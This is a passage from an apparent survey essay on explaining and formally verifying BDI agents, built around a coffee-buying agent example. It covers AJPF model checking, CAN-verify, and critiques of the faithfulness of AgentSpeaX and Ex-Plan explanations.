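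The ratings also don't reflect a limitation in what the system can explain. The answer to "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" received top marks, but in the workflow that Sushri and colleagues describe, the explainer works from the question and the self-model, without a log of the student's simulation. It can describe how VERA generally turns parameters into results, but it cannot find out what produced this particular result. A similar self-model of the coffee agent could explain why the kitchen plan comes first, but not why the agent ended up at the shop last Tuesday.

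The researchers had already used the same questions on SAMI, a program that connects online students with one another, and they take the result on VERA as a sign that the method generalises. They next plan classroom trials, studies of different groups of users, and software to build the self-model automatically.

### One trace, several readers

An execution trace has the record of the particular run that VERA's explainer lacks, but few people can read one. Yan, Burattini and colleagues keep the trace and describe it again at three levels: implementation, design and domain. For the trip to the kitchen, the three accounts might be:

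| Level | Reader | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | A programmer looking for a bug | The event `+!getCoffee` arrived, the condition `staffCardAvailable` held, and the interpreter selected the first plan |
| Design | An engineer who knows the agent's goals but not its code | The agent had the goal of getting coffee, believed a staff card was available and committed itself to kitchen coffee |
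| Domain | A visitor to the building | The agent went to the kitchen because staff can get free coffee there |

A program could produce the first two accounts from the log by replacing code with standard phrases. But the log does not contain the fact that the coffee is free, so somebody has to add it before the explainer can produce the third.

XPLAIN already adjusted its output in a simpler way, by tagging steps with a viewpoint so that a doctor did not have to read about record-keeping that only a programmer would care about. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) places beside a BDI agent a separate explainer, which has information on which events trigger which plans. The explainer can then vary how much detail it gives, for instance by answering briefly when time is short. Choosing a level for a type of reader still does not account for what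 the individual listener already believes, so *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) follows Miller in treating explanation as a conversation.

There is some evidence that an intermediate description helps. The framework in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns a trace into a structured, step-by-step report and then produces a short narrative for the user. Human judges and language models both rated these narratives more faithful and more complete than those a language model wrote when prompted to explain the trace.

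Sebastian Rodriguez and John Thangarajah offer design patterns that programmers can reuse from one agent to the next. One is TriQPAN, short for trigger, query, process, action and notify. In the coffee agent, the new goal might be the trigger. The agent would then check for a staff card (query), choose a plan (process), adopt it (action) and report all this to the explainer (notify). If agents record every decision in the same form, one explainer can serve many of them. But the records would not show why the kitchen comes first unless the programmer included that reason too.

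### When the program changes and the self-model does not

Suppose the university starts charging for kitchen coffee, and the programmer moves the shop plan to the top of the file. Nobody updates the self-model, which still puts the kitchen first "because the coffee is free". The agent now skips the kitchen even when it has a staff card. An explainer that relied on the old self-model might produce a fluent but false explanation that no card was available, since under that model a missing card is the only reason to skip the kitchen.

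Swartout saw this danger in explanations that programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program, since programmers can change the code without changing the text. The same danger applies to VERA's self-model, because a change to the software may require someone to manually update the documentation, the self-model and the converted file.

Some mismatches are deliberate. Miller allows for approximation, and Swartout suggests that an explainer might tell "white lies", as teachers do. An early version of the digitalis advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one used a sliding scale. Swartout would explain the threshold first because it is easier to grasp, then describe how the program works. Such a simplification does little harm if the listener learns that it is one. Drift is worse because neither the listener nor the explainer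 has any sign that the model is wrong.

The usual reply is that software can generate the self-model, so nobody has to remember to update it. If it is generated from the code, each new version of the program gets a matching self-model. But the programmer's reasons were never in the code, and Swartout thought they would be difficult to recover. A program that tried to recover them would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN has. It would also have to guess, because more than one set of reasons may fit the same code. For example, price and distance would both explain why the kitchen comes first.

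Design documents may contain the reasons, but they can go out of date just as a self-model can. XPLAIN avoids this by producing the program and the record of reasons together from the same knowledge, so the two agree as long as nobody edits the program by hand. Programmers can write some parts themselves, and XPLAIN can translate those parts into English, but it has no record from which to justify them. Swartout also reports that working out how to represent the medical facts and principles was a major effort, after which generating the program was relatively easy.

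A team that lacks the resources for this could still make the explanation part of the specification. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) proposes treating explainability as a non-functional requirement, the category engineers use for qualities such as speed and reliability. The team could then refuse to release a new plan order until someone had revised the reason for it. A program could compare the order in the self-model with the order in the code and report any difference. It could not check the reason "because the coffee is free" in the same way, since nothing in the code corresponds to that statement.

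## The view that assurance should come from verification

Someone deciding whether to trust the coffee agent with the university's money may only want to know that it will never do certain things, such as pay at the shop when it believes it has no money. They may not care why the kitchen plan comes first. A proof covers any trip, past or future, that fits its model of the world, while an explanation covers one past trip. People also benefit from a proof without having to ask a question.

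On the third view, confidence in an agent should come mainly from proofs of this kind. People who hold this view can still value explanation. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) want agents that can explain their choices, but they offer a certifying authority the result of a formal check. They compare the agent with a pilot. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely examine the pilot's decisions further. If a program makes those decisions, engineers can examine them in detail.

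### Does anyone need the explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questioned the general demand for explanation. He argued that medicine already relies on many decisions whose basis is opaque. He thinks that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining how a result came about can matter less than producing it reliably and checking its accuracy by experiment.

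In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins objected to principles that require AI in general to be explicable. He argued that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whatever kind of system makes it, so a blanket requirement would burden many harmless uses of AI. He also argued that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that these people could write an ordinary program using those considerations and would not need machine learning.

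Both were writing mainly about machine learning, and neither asked for mathematical proof. London's remedy is closer to a clinical trial, which samples cases, than to a model checker. Their arguments weaken the case for requiring explanation but don't show that formal verification should replace it.

The coffee agent is the sort of ordinary program Robbins had in mind. Its programmer wrote the acceptable considerations into the context conditions, and a checker can confirm that the agent complies with them. But people often recognise a bad reason without a list of good ones. Suppose a department head learns that the agent went to the shop because a stranger sent it a message. She may object at once, although she would never have thought to write a requirement about messages. A requirement has to be written before anyone can prove that the agent meets it, and an explanation is one way to find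 out that one is missing.

### How a checker searches an agent program

Fisher and his colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language descended from AgentSpeak, and check them with a tool called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can backtrack and try a different execution path. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can search the agent's own code without a separate model of the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that this search happens before the agent is deployed and therefore does not slow it down.

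Requirements for AJPF can use five operators besides the temporal ones. Dennis and colleagues define each by the data it refers to:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| **B** f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| **G** f | f is among the agent's goals |
| **I** f | f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| **A** f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
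| **P** f | f is a percept (something the sensors could report) that holds in the environment |

A checker cannot go through endless runs one at a time. The standard method, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also describes, is to look for a single run that breaks the requirement:

1. The checker negates the requirement and turns the result into a Büchi automaton. This is a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it if the run keeps returning to a marked state of the machine.
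2. It pairs each state of the program with the state the automaton would be in at that point. The pairs form a larger graph, the product.
3. It searches the product for a loop that it can reach from the start and that passes through a marked state. The number of states is finite, so if any run breaks the requirement, such a loop exists.
4. If it finds one, it returns the run as a counterexample. If it finishes the search without finding one, the requirement holds in every run.

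The agent also needs percepts during the search. Engineers work out from the program which percepts could reach the agent, then write a simple environment that supplies them at random. AJPF explores both branches of each random choice, however unlikely either is, so it checks a sensor fault that happens once in a million trips as thoroughly as an ordinary reading.

This way of modelling the world is cautious, because an "always" property that holds under arbitrary percepts does not depend on the world behaving as expected. It can also produce false alarms. In a cruise control example, Dennis and colleagues had AJPF check a case in which a driver braked and accelerated at the same time. They add that a faulty sensor might report this, so the case may be more realistic than it looks.

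Checking an agent against arbitrary percepts also takes a lot of computation. If the coffee agent's four yes-or-no facts can all change whenever it acts, there are 16 combinations at the start and 16 more after each action. A three-step trip to the shop has 16⁴ = 65,536 possible percept histories. Many lead to the same state, which the checker needs to explore only once, but the numbers still grow quickly as engineers add facts and actions.

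### The coffee agent at the till

Consider the requirement that the agent never pays at the shop unless it believed it had money. In AJPF's terms, a first attempt might be:

□ (**A** pay at shop → **B** has money)

This property has the same form as one that Dennis and colleagues proved of their cruise control agent, which accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The negation of the payment property is that at some moment the agent's latest action was to pay and it does not believe it has money. The automaton for this negation needs only two states, "watching" and "caught", of which "caught" is the marked state. It starts in "watching", moves to "caught" when it reads such a moment, and stays there.

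The shop plan has `haveMoney` as its context condition. The checker starts the agent with money and no other way to get coffee, so the agent adopts the plan and walks to the shop. The walk is an action, so the percepts may change, and the search forks. On one branch the agent still has its money, and on the other it discovers that its wallet is missing and drops the belief `haveMoney`. The plan does not test the condition again, so the agent pays anyway, the automaton moves to "caught", and the checker returns the run. Fisher and his colleagues illustrate agent programs with a food-buying plan that also tests for money before the trip to the shop.

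The programmer can repair the plan by giving payment a goal of its own, with its own condition:

```
+!getCoffee : haveMoney <- goto(shop); !payAtShop; getCoffee(shop).
+!payAtShop : haveMoney <- pay(shop).
```

An agent that loses its wallet on the way now has no usable plan for paying, so it does not pay. To keep the search small, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time and that percepts change only when the agent acts. The repair relies on this assumption because it means the wallet cannot be stolen between the test and the payment.

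The checker may still report a violation. Suppose the agent spends its last coin on the coffee and then senses that it has no money. By the definition of **A**, paying remains its latest action until it does something else. The formula is then false, although the agent has done nothing wrong, because the English requirement was about what the agent believed before paying and the formula is about what it believes just afterwards.

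An engineer could try a different formula, requiring that the agent not pay before it first believes it has money. This avoids the false alarm, but the unrepaired program would pass too, because that agent believed it had money when it set off. The engineer could instead keep the first formula and write the environment so that news about money arrives only after the agent's next action. The repaired program then passes and the unrepaired one still fails, but the result depends on one more assumption about the world. Most of the effort in checking this one requirement about buying coffee goes into defining what it means.

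### Satellites, an aircraft and a taxi

The most detailed published results from Dennis and colleagues concern satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. A Gwendolen agent on each satellite decides where to go and what to do if a fuel line breaks, while conventional control software steers. The team ran AJPF on a laptop with these results, where the states are those of the product:

| Property | States | Time |
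|---|---|---|
| If planning and steering succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position in a line | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, when one thruster can break and switching fuel lines always cures it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, when any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
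| If four satellites respond to orders, a lead agent that believes they are in a square eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The second property covers faults in only one thruster because the conditions for the other two made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. The last search took almost as long as the third, although it had only a fifth as many states, because the time also depends on how much reasoning the agent does to reach each new state.

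The team had already tested the software in simulation and on a physical test rig, and had written a "gremlin" agent to cause faults in the simulation, but model checking still found cases that the plans did not cover. In one, a thruster broke again after the agent had fixed it. The team added plans to handle these cases. Fisher and his colleagues also describe a bug in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a broken fuel line tried to go to two places at once. Bugs like these depend on the exact order of events, which testing is unlikely to produce by chance.

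For an unmanned aircraft, the same group translated three of the British Rules of the Air into formulas and verified them against a Gwendolen agent. In words, the formulas were:

- If the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its direction is to the right.
- If it believes it is turning as part of its navigation near an aerodrome, and does not believe it has been told otherwise, it does not believe its direction is to the right.
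- If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi.

Fisher and his colleagues say that this sort of work can expose inconsistencies in the rules. For example, under the first two formulas, an agent making a routine turn near an aerodrome while something approached head-on would have to both believe and not believe that its direction was to the right. Both formulas can hold in every run only if the agent never believes that all these conditions hold at once, for instance because it stops regarding a turn as routine once it starts avoiding a collision. A human pilot would probably resolve the conflict without noticing it, but a programmer has to decide what the agent should do.

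Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified a driverless taxi that moves around a grid. Using AJPF, which explored 25,465 states, they confirmed that when a collision is unavoidable, the taxi heads for an obstacle that would do it low damage, or moderate damage if there is no low-damage obstacle. The search covered every way of classifying the obstacles, but only for one ride with three obstacles in fixed positions. The researchers say they were testing the agent's plans, not its fitness for real roads. "Damage" here means physical damage to the taxi, so the property would still hold if someone had classified pedestrians as low-damage obstacles and the taxi hit one to reduce damage to itself.

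### Good reasons and good outcomes

All these properties concern what the agent believes, wants and does. Fisher and his colleagues defend this focus by arguing that nobody has a perfect model of the world, so nobody can prove what an action will actually lead to. They also argue that people judge one another in much the same way, by whether someone made the safest choice they could with the information they had. A proof about beliefs distinguishes an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that does so unknowingly, and the group considers ruling out the first the most important part of verifying such a system.

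Engineers need further assumptions to prove that an agent's good decisions will lead to good outcomes. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. They wrote these assumptions into the theorem, and an automatic prover derived the conclusion. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could always be in a different square from the robot.

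In the cruise control example, one of the further premises came from other researchers, who had analysed the motion of the cars and proved that the cars would not collide if they accelerated only when a certain formula for safe distance held. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent, which also had goals such as driving at the speed limit, still accelerated only when it believed the distance was safe. Together, the two results support a claim about real cars, provided that the agent's belief about safety matches the formula.

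Fisher and his colleagues also claim that they can verify *why* an agent chooses something as well as what it chooses. But the property about money would hold even of an agent that always believed it had money and never consulted that belief when deciding whether to pay. The belief would not be a reason for paying, even though the agent would have it whenever it paid.

The arbitrary percepts largely answer this objection because they include runs in which the agent arrives at the shop without money. An agent that paid regardless would violate the property in those runs, so if the property holds, paying must depend on the belief or on something that always accompanies it. This resembles Debrief's method of removing a fact and rerunning the decision, except that the checker covers every combination of the modelled percepts. However, the check covers only the reasons that someone wrote into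 the formula, so a proof about money does not show whether the agent also consulted the price.

### Checkers for other agent languages

AJPF's results hold for an agent that chooses among usable plans as the Gwendolen interpreter does. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues (2024), in *CAN-VERIFY*, point out that Gwendolen takes only the first usable plan, while the formal definitions of BDI languages usually allow any of them. A Gwendolen coffee agent with the kitchen plan first would never choose the shop while it had a staff card. A proof about "every run" of this agent would therefore not cover trips to the shop with a staff card, and would not apply to an interpreter that chose differently.

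CAN-verify checks programs in CAN, an extension of AgentSpeak with parallel tasks and built-in recovery from failure. It translates the program and the rules of the language into a formalism called bigraphs, uses one tool to generate every possible execution, and passes the result to PRISM, a standard model checker. Programmers do not need to know temporal logic, because CAN-verify automatically checks whether a task always or sometimes succeeds and accepts extra requirements in a fixed English wording, such as that a certain belief eventually holds in all possible executions.

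Xu and colleagues demonstrate it on a drone that has to analyse dust and take photographs at the same time. Each task needs both working memory and storage, and can begin only when both are free. CAN-verify reported that the mission did not always succeed. The program shows how it can fail:

1. Both tasks begin, since memory and storage are free.
2. The dust task takes the memory.
3. The photo task takes the storage.
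4. The dust task now needs storage to send its results, and the photo task needs memory to compress its pictures. Neither can continue.

When Xu and colleagues made the drone do one task after the other, the mission succeeded in every run. Like AJPF, the tool scales poorly. For a robot that patrols a building, the time to build the model rose exponentially with the number of floors, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. Xu and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because programmers would use the tool at design time.

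Verification of Soar and ACT-R agents is less developed. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a translator from Soar to the model checker nuXmv, for an agent that helps a person fly an air taxi. The translator turns each Soar rule's conditions into a case in the model and its actions into changes in the model's variables. The team had shown that the human and the agent together would behave as required if each met its own requirements, and they used the translator to get evidence that the Soar program met the agent's requirements. Because nuXmv checks the translation rather than the program itself, an error in the translator could invalidate the result.

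The groundwork for ACT-R came surprisingly late, given how widely the architecture is used. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) complained that implementations of cognitive architectures and their models were typically ad hoc, which made formal reasoning about them difficult. They defined the core of ACT-R mathematically and translated it into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language based on logical rules, to provide a basis for analysing ACT-R models. A checker needs such a definition because it cannot establish anything about a model until the exact effect of each rule is specified.

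### The tools in 2025 and 2026

AJPF is still used, for example in *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings that puts a BDI agent in charge of the robot's safety function and model checks that agent. Model checking suits this design because a small agent with one job has far fewer states than a controller for the whole robot. The project also uses Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier deduces whether a program meets its specification in every execution.

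Deductive proof may help when a system has too many possible states to search. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that interacting agents can produce too many combinations for either model checking or thorough testing. It proposes using proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which check each step of a proof that a person builds. A proof assistant can handle a statement about any number of agents or squares, whereas AJPF had to list all nine squares of the rescue grid. The drawback is that people have to find the proof.

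Some newer tools called "verification" tools check much less. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) presents a program that tests whether each step in a finite sequence of states and actions obeys a set of rules. The program always finishes, whereas AJPF is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. But it checks only the sequences it is given, so it can show that a past trip followed the rules but not that future trips will.

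Researchers have also begun to apply model checking to agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models whose states record the agent's task, its memory and the tools it has called. Some of these treat the language model as an oracle that might return any answer, much as AJPF treats the coffee agent's sensors. The survey also covers probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. Dennis and colleagues had wanted results of this kind, such as a theorem that if sensor data is correct and actions succeed, each 98 per cent of the time, then in 97 per cent of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state.

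### Who checks the requirement?

The usual objection to this view is that a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the environment. In the examples above, the property verified for the taxi did not cover the kind of damage that matters to pedestrians, and the theorem about the rescue robot assumed that the person stayed still. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes modelling the environment as a general problem for programs that interact with the outside world, because either the user has to vouch for the assumptions about that world or a tool has to guess them.

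Supporters of verification can fairly answer that explanations also depend on assumptions, which are usually left unstated. Dennis and colleagues designed their method so that the assumptions appear in the theorem, so a critic who doubts that the buried person will stay still can see which part of the argument to reject. The guarantee clearly does not cover an explainer that engineers add after the check or a rule that the agent learns in use, so each needs a separate argument.

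A missing requirement is harder to deal with because the theorem contains no sign of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can check that they match the system's purpose. They could then notice that the coffee agent's property limits when the agent may pay but not how often, so an agent with enough money could keep buying coffee without violating the property.

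## Whether the explanation matches what the agent did

An agent's behaviour is also hard to explain when it buys coffee repeatedly. Suppose the coffee agent goes to the shop twice in one day, in the morning when Ann is out and again in the afternoon even though she is at her desk. The explanation should include Ann's absence only for the morning trip.

An explanation read from a goal-plan tree can be unfaithful in this way because the tree describes the agent's options, not a particular run. Winikoff's rules use a single mark on each option to record whether its condition held. His factors have a place for a time tag, but the formal rules omit it. If the mark records that Ann was out, the afternoon's explanation wrongly includes her absence as a reason, and if it records that she was in, the morning's explanation wrongly includes a preference for the shop over her office.

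Plans that call themselves make this worse. A cleaning robot might have a plan that checks one location, moves to the next and then adopts the goal of checking locations again. Showing every repetition could make the tree infinite, but showing the plan only once would leave one node to represent dozens of separate decisions.

A failed attempt can cause the explanation to reverse the agent's preference. Suppose the coffee agent walks to Ann's office, finds Ann but no pods, and goes to the shop instead. Because Ann was in, the office option's condition held, so Winikoff's valuing rule produces the explanation that the agent preferred shop coffee to office coffee, even though it tried the office first. The 2021 version of the algorithm would at least add the failed attempt to the explanation.

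### Explaining from the plans that ran

AgentSpeaX, which Winikoff and colleagues presented in 2026, bases its explanations on a time-stamped record of the agent's run. In this record, each plan appears with the values its variables had when it was used, and a step may be an action, a change to the agent's beliefs, a test of a belief or a new goal.

The agent sends this information to a separate explainer as it runs. A question has to name both an action and a time, as in "why did you go to the shop at time 9?".

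The explainer finds the plan that contained the action and when the agent adopted that plan. It then applies much the same rules as for the goal-plan tree, but uses the goals that plans served instead of the tree's goal nodes, and context conditions instead of the conditions on the tree's options. Each factor now has the time at which it applied, so the explainer can cite Ann's absence for the morning trip and leave it out for the afternoon one.

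AgentSpeaX also distinguishes between lacking a belief and believing that something is false, which is easy to lose in translation. When Jason evaluates `not annInOffice`, the condition succeeds if the agent has no belief that Ann is in, even if it has no belief that she is out. *AgentSpeak*, Charles University's introduction for students, notes that Jason has a separate symbol, `~`, for believing that something is false. AgentSpeaX records a failed condition as the absence of a belief, so translating it as "I believed Ann was out" would overstate what the program established.

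### Dropping what earlier steps secured

The precondition rule relies on a procedure called Residual. Given a precondition C and the set S of facts that earlier steps secured, Residual returns a condition C′ that fills the gap:

S ∧ C′ ⊨ C

In words, S and C′ together guarantee C. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write C as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of conditions that must all hold.
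2. Delete from each alternative any condition that is in S.
3. Discard any alternative that is now empty.
4. If no alternatives remain, report nothing. Otherwise, report that at least one of the remaining alternatives held.

The kitchen machine has one alternative, {has a card, in the kitchen}. If earlier steps made both conditions true, the set becomes empty and the explainer reports nothing. If the agent was already carrying a card when it started, only "in the kitchen" is removed, and the explainer reports the agent's belief that it had a card.

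The third step causes a mistake when there is more than one alternative. Suppose the machine accepts either a card or a coin, and the agent has fetched a card but has no coin. The alternatives are {has a card} and {has a coin}. The first becomes empty and the procedure discards it. The second remains, so the explainer reports that the agent believed it had a coin. This output meets the formal requirement, because a card and a coin together guarantee "a card or a coin", but the agent never believed it had a coin. If any alternative becomes empty, the procedure should instead report nothing, because the earlier steps have already secured the whole precondition.

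### Why did you pick up the garbage at time 2?

Winikoff and colleagues demonstrate AgentSpeaX on a cleaning robot adapted from an example that comes with Jason. The robot, `r1`, moves through a grid of slots looking for garbage to carry to a disposal point. Two of its plans are for checking slots. If the robot believes there is no garbage where it is, it moves to the next slot and checks again. If it believes there is some, it deals with the garbage. In the recorded run, the robot moves on at time 1, picks up garbage at time 2, moves towards the disposal point at time 3 and drops the garbage at time 4.

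The published excerpt of the answer for time 2 contains eight factors. The label "ccond" marks the context condition of a plan that the robot used, and "ncond" marks the condition of a plan that it could not use.

| Printed factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | At time 1 the robot was checking slots, using the plan for an empty slot |
| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | It had no belief that there was garbage at its location |
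| `desire checkslot_base@2` | At time 2 it was still checking slots, now using the plan for a slot with garbage |
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | It believed there was garbage at its location |
| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | It could not use the plan for an empty slot, because "no garbage" failed |
| `desire carry_to@2`, `desire take@2`, `desire ensure_pick_rec@2` | It was carrying out the nested stages of dealing with the garbage |

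The time stamps do useful work here. Without them, the explanation would cite both garbage and no garbage as conditions of the same action.

Other parts of the output are less helpful. The `checkslot` lines show plan names, although the desire rule calls for goals. Both plans serve the single goal `check(slots)`, so a reader could easily mistake them for two different desires. The "ncond" line is redundant given `garbage(r1)@2`, since each plan's condition is the negation of the other's.

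The robot's belief at time 1 is a strange reason for picking something up. It appears because the first check contains the second, so the rules include everything behind the first check in the explanation. Each further empty slot would add another desire and another belief. On the seven-by-seven grid that Charles University describes for the original example, garbage in the last slot would come after 48 empty ones, so the explanation would include 96 lines about empty slots.

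The output contains no valuing, such as a preference for one plan over another. Yet when Winikoff and colleagues introduce their factors, their example has the robot answer that it preferred taking the garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. Under their rule, the robot can prefer one plan to another only if both are usable. In the program they tested, the plan for exploring further became unusable as soon as the robot believed there was garbage, so the robot could not have had this preference.

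### Can the explanation be wrong?

Winikoff and colleagues accept that their explanations may be incomplete or include additional factors, but claim several times, without proof, that the explanations are never incorrect. A proof would require defining, independently of the explainer's rules, what counts as contributing to a decision, and then showing that every factor the rules produce fits that definition. The paper gives the rules but no such definition.

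The claim could mean only that the agent had every belief the explainer cites, but the coin example contradicts even this. It could also mean that every cited factor contributed to the decision, as faithfulness requires. In that case, an explainer that cites extra factors that did not contribute is not faithful.

The paper also claims that its explanations are faithful when plans fail, and a companion paper, *The Secret Life of Traces* by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, repeats the claim. But none of the rules mentions a failed plan, and the case study tests recursion, repeated actions and negated conditions, not failure. In the example of the missing pods, AgentSpeaX could cite the agent's goal and its belief that it had money, but it has no rule for reporting that the agent had just tried the office. Since the office plan's condition still held, an explainer that inferred preferences from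 choices would make the same mistake as the tree.

Three assumptions limit which programs the explainer can handle:

- **Each action symbol belongs to one plan instance.** Suppose the agent is pursuing two goals, coffee and a clean cup, and both plans include `goto(kitchen)`. The explainer might attribute a single walk to both goals. The programmer has to give the steps different names, or the record has to show which plan each step came from. In the robot's record, time stamps on the steps distinguish one move to the next slot from another.
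- **The explainer ignores internal actions that nobody has modelled.** In Jason, an internal action is a step that runs inside the agent instead of in its environment. If the shop plan used one to compare prices, and gave up when the coffee was too expensive, the explanation would leave out the comparison.
- **The explainer traces only simple belief rules.** It can follow a rule that a room with visible debris is dirty, provided that the belief about debris is in the agent's database. It does not follow rules that call themselves, use negation or allow several ways to reach the same conclusion.

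Winikoff and colleagues say that these assumptions do not make explanations incorrect. That is plausible for the second and third, which mostly cause omissions, but if a program breaks the first, the explainer can cite a goal that had nothing to do with the action.

AgentSpeaX only partly handles plans triggered by a change in belief. Explaining one would require identifying what changed the belief, which may have been something the agent did earlier. The original Jason robot has such a plan, which starts when the robot comes to believe there is garbage at its location. The case study instead uses a simplified version of the program, in which that belief is a condition on a plan for the goal of checking slots, so it doesn't test explanations of belief-triggered plans.

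The researchers also translated the robot's record by hand. Ancona and colleagues have built a logger that records what Jason perceives and selects in each cycle, without changing the agent's code, but the program that would convert this log into the explainer's input format did not yet exist. Winikoff and colleagues say that translating by hand does not affect the correctness of the computation, which is fair for the rules. But the explanation also depends on the accuracy of the record. If the translator had attached a step to the wrong plan, the explainer would have produced an explanation of something that didn't happen.

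### Is the first plan the preferred plan?

Jason checks plans in the order they appear in the program and selects the first usable one. If the kitchen and shop plans are both usable and the kitchen plan comes first, Jason selects the kitchen plan, but it is unclear whether this means the agent preferred the kitchen.

AgentSpeaX's general valuing rule allows a preference to come from the order of the plans. Its rules for Jason, like those for ordered options in a goal-plan tree, are stricter and produce a valuing only when there is additional information about preferences.

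The looser policy has some merit, because the order of the plans does determine the choice, and some programmers choose that order carefully. If the programmer swapped the plans, the agent would go to the shop. But the agent does not compare the two plans, and their order may be an accident of typing. "I preferred the kitchen" also suggests that the agent would favour the kitchen in other situations, such as when choosing where to get tea, and the order of two coffee plans is no evidence of that.

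An agent can have preferences in a fuller sense. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that take a user's preferences and moral values into account when selecting plans. If the coffee agent ranked its options by price in this way, "I preferred the kitchen because it was cheaper" would describe its decision. For an ordinary Jason agent, "the kitchen plan came first" is the better explanation because it is true whatever the programmer intended. It leaves out the programmer's reason for choosing that order, which the record does not contain.

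Davies and Esfandiari suggest recording how the agent chose between usable plans, whether by order, priority or some other tie-break. An explainer could then report that the agent chose by order when it did, and report a preference only when the agent had used one.

### Conditions and causes

Some of the conditions an explanation cites may have made no difference to the action, even if all of them held. Suppose the agent has two plans that both begin with going to the kitchen. It uses the machine there if it has a staff card and makes instant coffee otherwise. If someone asks why it went to the kitchen, AgentSpeaX cites the agent's belief that it had a card, because this was the context condition of the plan it used. But the agent would have gone to the kitchen either way, so the belief explains only its choice of plan.

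Davies and Esfandiari's Ex-Plan avoids some of this by citing less. It requires a question of the form "why X rather than Y?", and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the plan that produced X.
2. It finds a plan that contains Y. If there are several, it takes the one whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of the first plan.
3. It lists the conditions that only the plan for Y requires.
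4. For each of these, it searches backwards through the record for the last event that made the condition fail.

In the main Ex-Plan example, a household robot orders beer instead of fetching one from the fridge. To explain this, Ex-Plan returns the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge. The answer is short, and someone can check that moment in the record.

It can still be unclear whether such an event caused the action. In another of their examples, a robot learns that there is heavy foot traffic in the dining room, so it changes its next room from the dining room to the kitchen and cleans the kitchen. The plan for the dining room requires that it is the next room and that it is not crowded, so Ex-Plan cites both failures. If an engineer deletes the belief about foot traffic just before the robot chooses a plan, the robot still cleans the kitchen, because the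 traffic affected the choice only by changing the next room, which has already happened. If she instead stops the traffic report from reaching the robot, it never changes its next room and should clean the dining room.

### Change the belief and run it again

An engineer can test faithfulness directly by changing a cited belief and seeing whether the action changes:

1. Restore the agent's beliefs, goals and unfinished plans to what they were just before the decision.
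2. Run the agent without changing anything, to confirm that it repeats the action.
3. Restore it again, change one belief that the explanation cites, and compare what the agent does.
4. Do the same for beliefs that the explanation does not cite.

If the action stays the same in the third step, the cited belief may not have influenced it. If the action changes in the fourth step, the explanation has left something out. Johnson's Debrief used such reruns to produce its explanations, but here they would check explanations produced by another method.

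Deleting the cleaning robot's belief in garbage at time 2 should make it move on to the next slot, which would confirm that the belief mattered. If there had been garbage in the first slot at time 1, and the robot had picked it up straight away, it would have been on its way to the disposal point at time 2. The belief from time 1 therefore helps explain why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, but not why it picks up garbage when it finds some. Before running the test, an engineer has to decide which of these the question was about.

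The change also has to last until the agent chooses a plan. If she deletes the belief but leaves the garbage in the simulated grid, the robot may perceive it again and restore the belief before choosing, so she would need to change what the robot perceives. If either of two beliefs would have been enough for the action, she has to change both at once. If the agent chooses at random among usable plans, a single rerun is weak evidence, and she has to compare how often it takes the action over many runs with and without the change. To test a claimed preference, she can change the ranking or order of the plans instead of a belief.

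Davies and Esfandiari have built much of what such a test needs. They ran their examples in MicroASL, a small AgentSpeak interpreter that gives them exact control over a run and lets them add beliefs at set times. They found this difficult in Jason without writing a full simulated environment. But they used MicroASL to produce records for Ex-Plan, which they designed to avoid simulating the alternatives. Winikoff and colleagues did not test their explanations by intervention either.

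A convincing trial would cover many decisions in programs that the explainer's designers had not written, including repeated actions, plans that call themselves and plans that replaced failed ones. It would use records taken directly from the interpreter, not translated by hand. For each explainer, it would measure what share of the cited beliefs changed the action and how many uncited beliefs also did.

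## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

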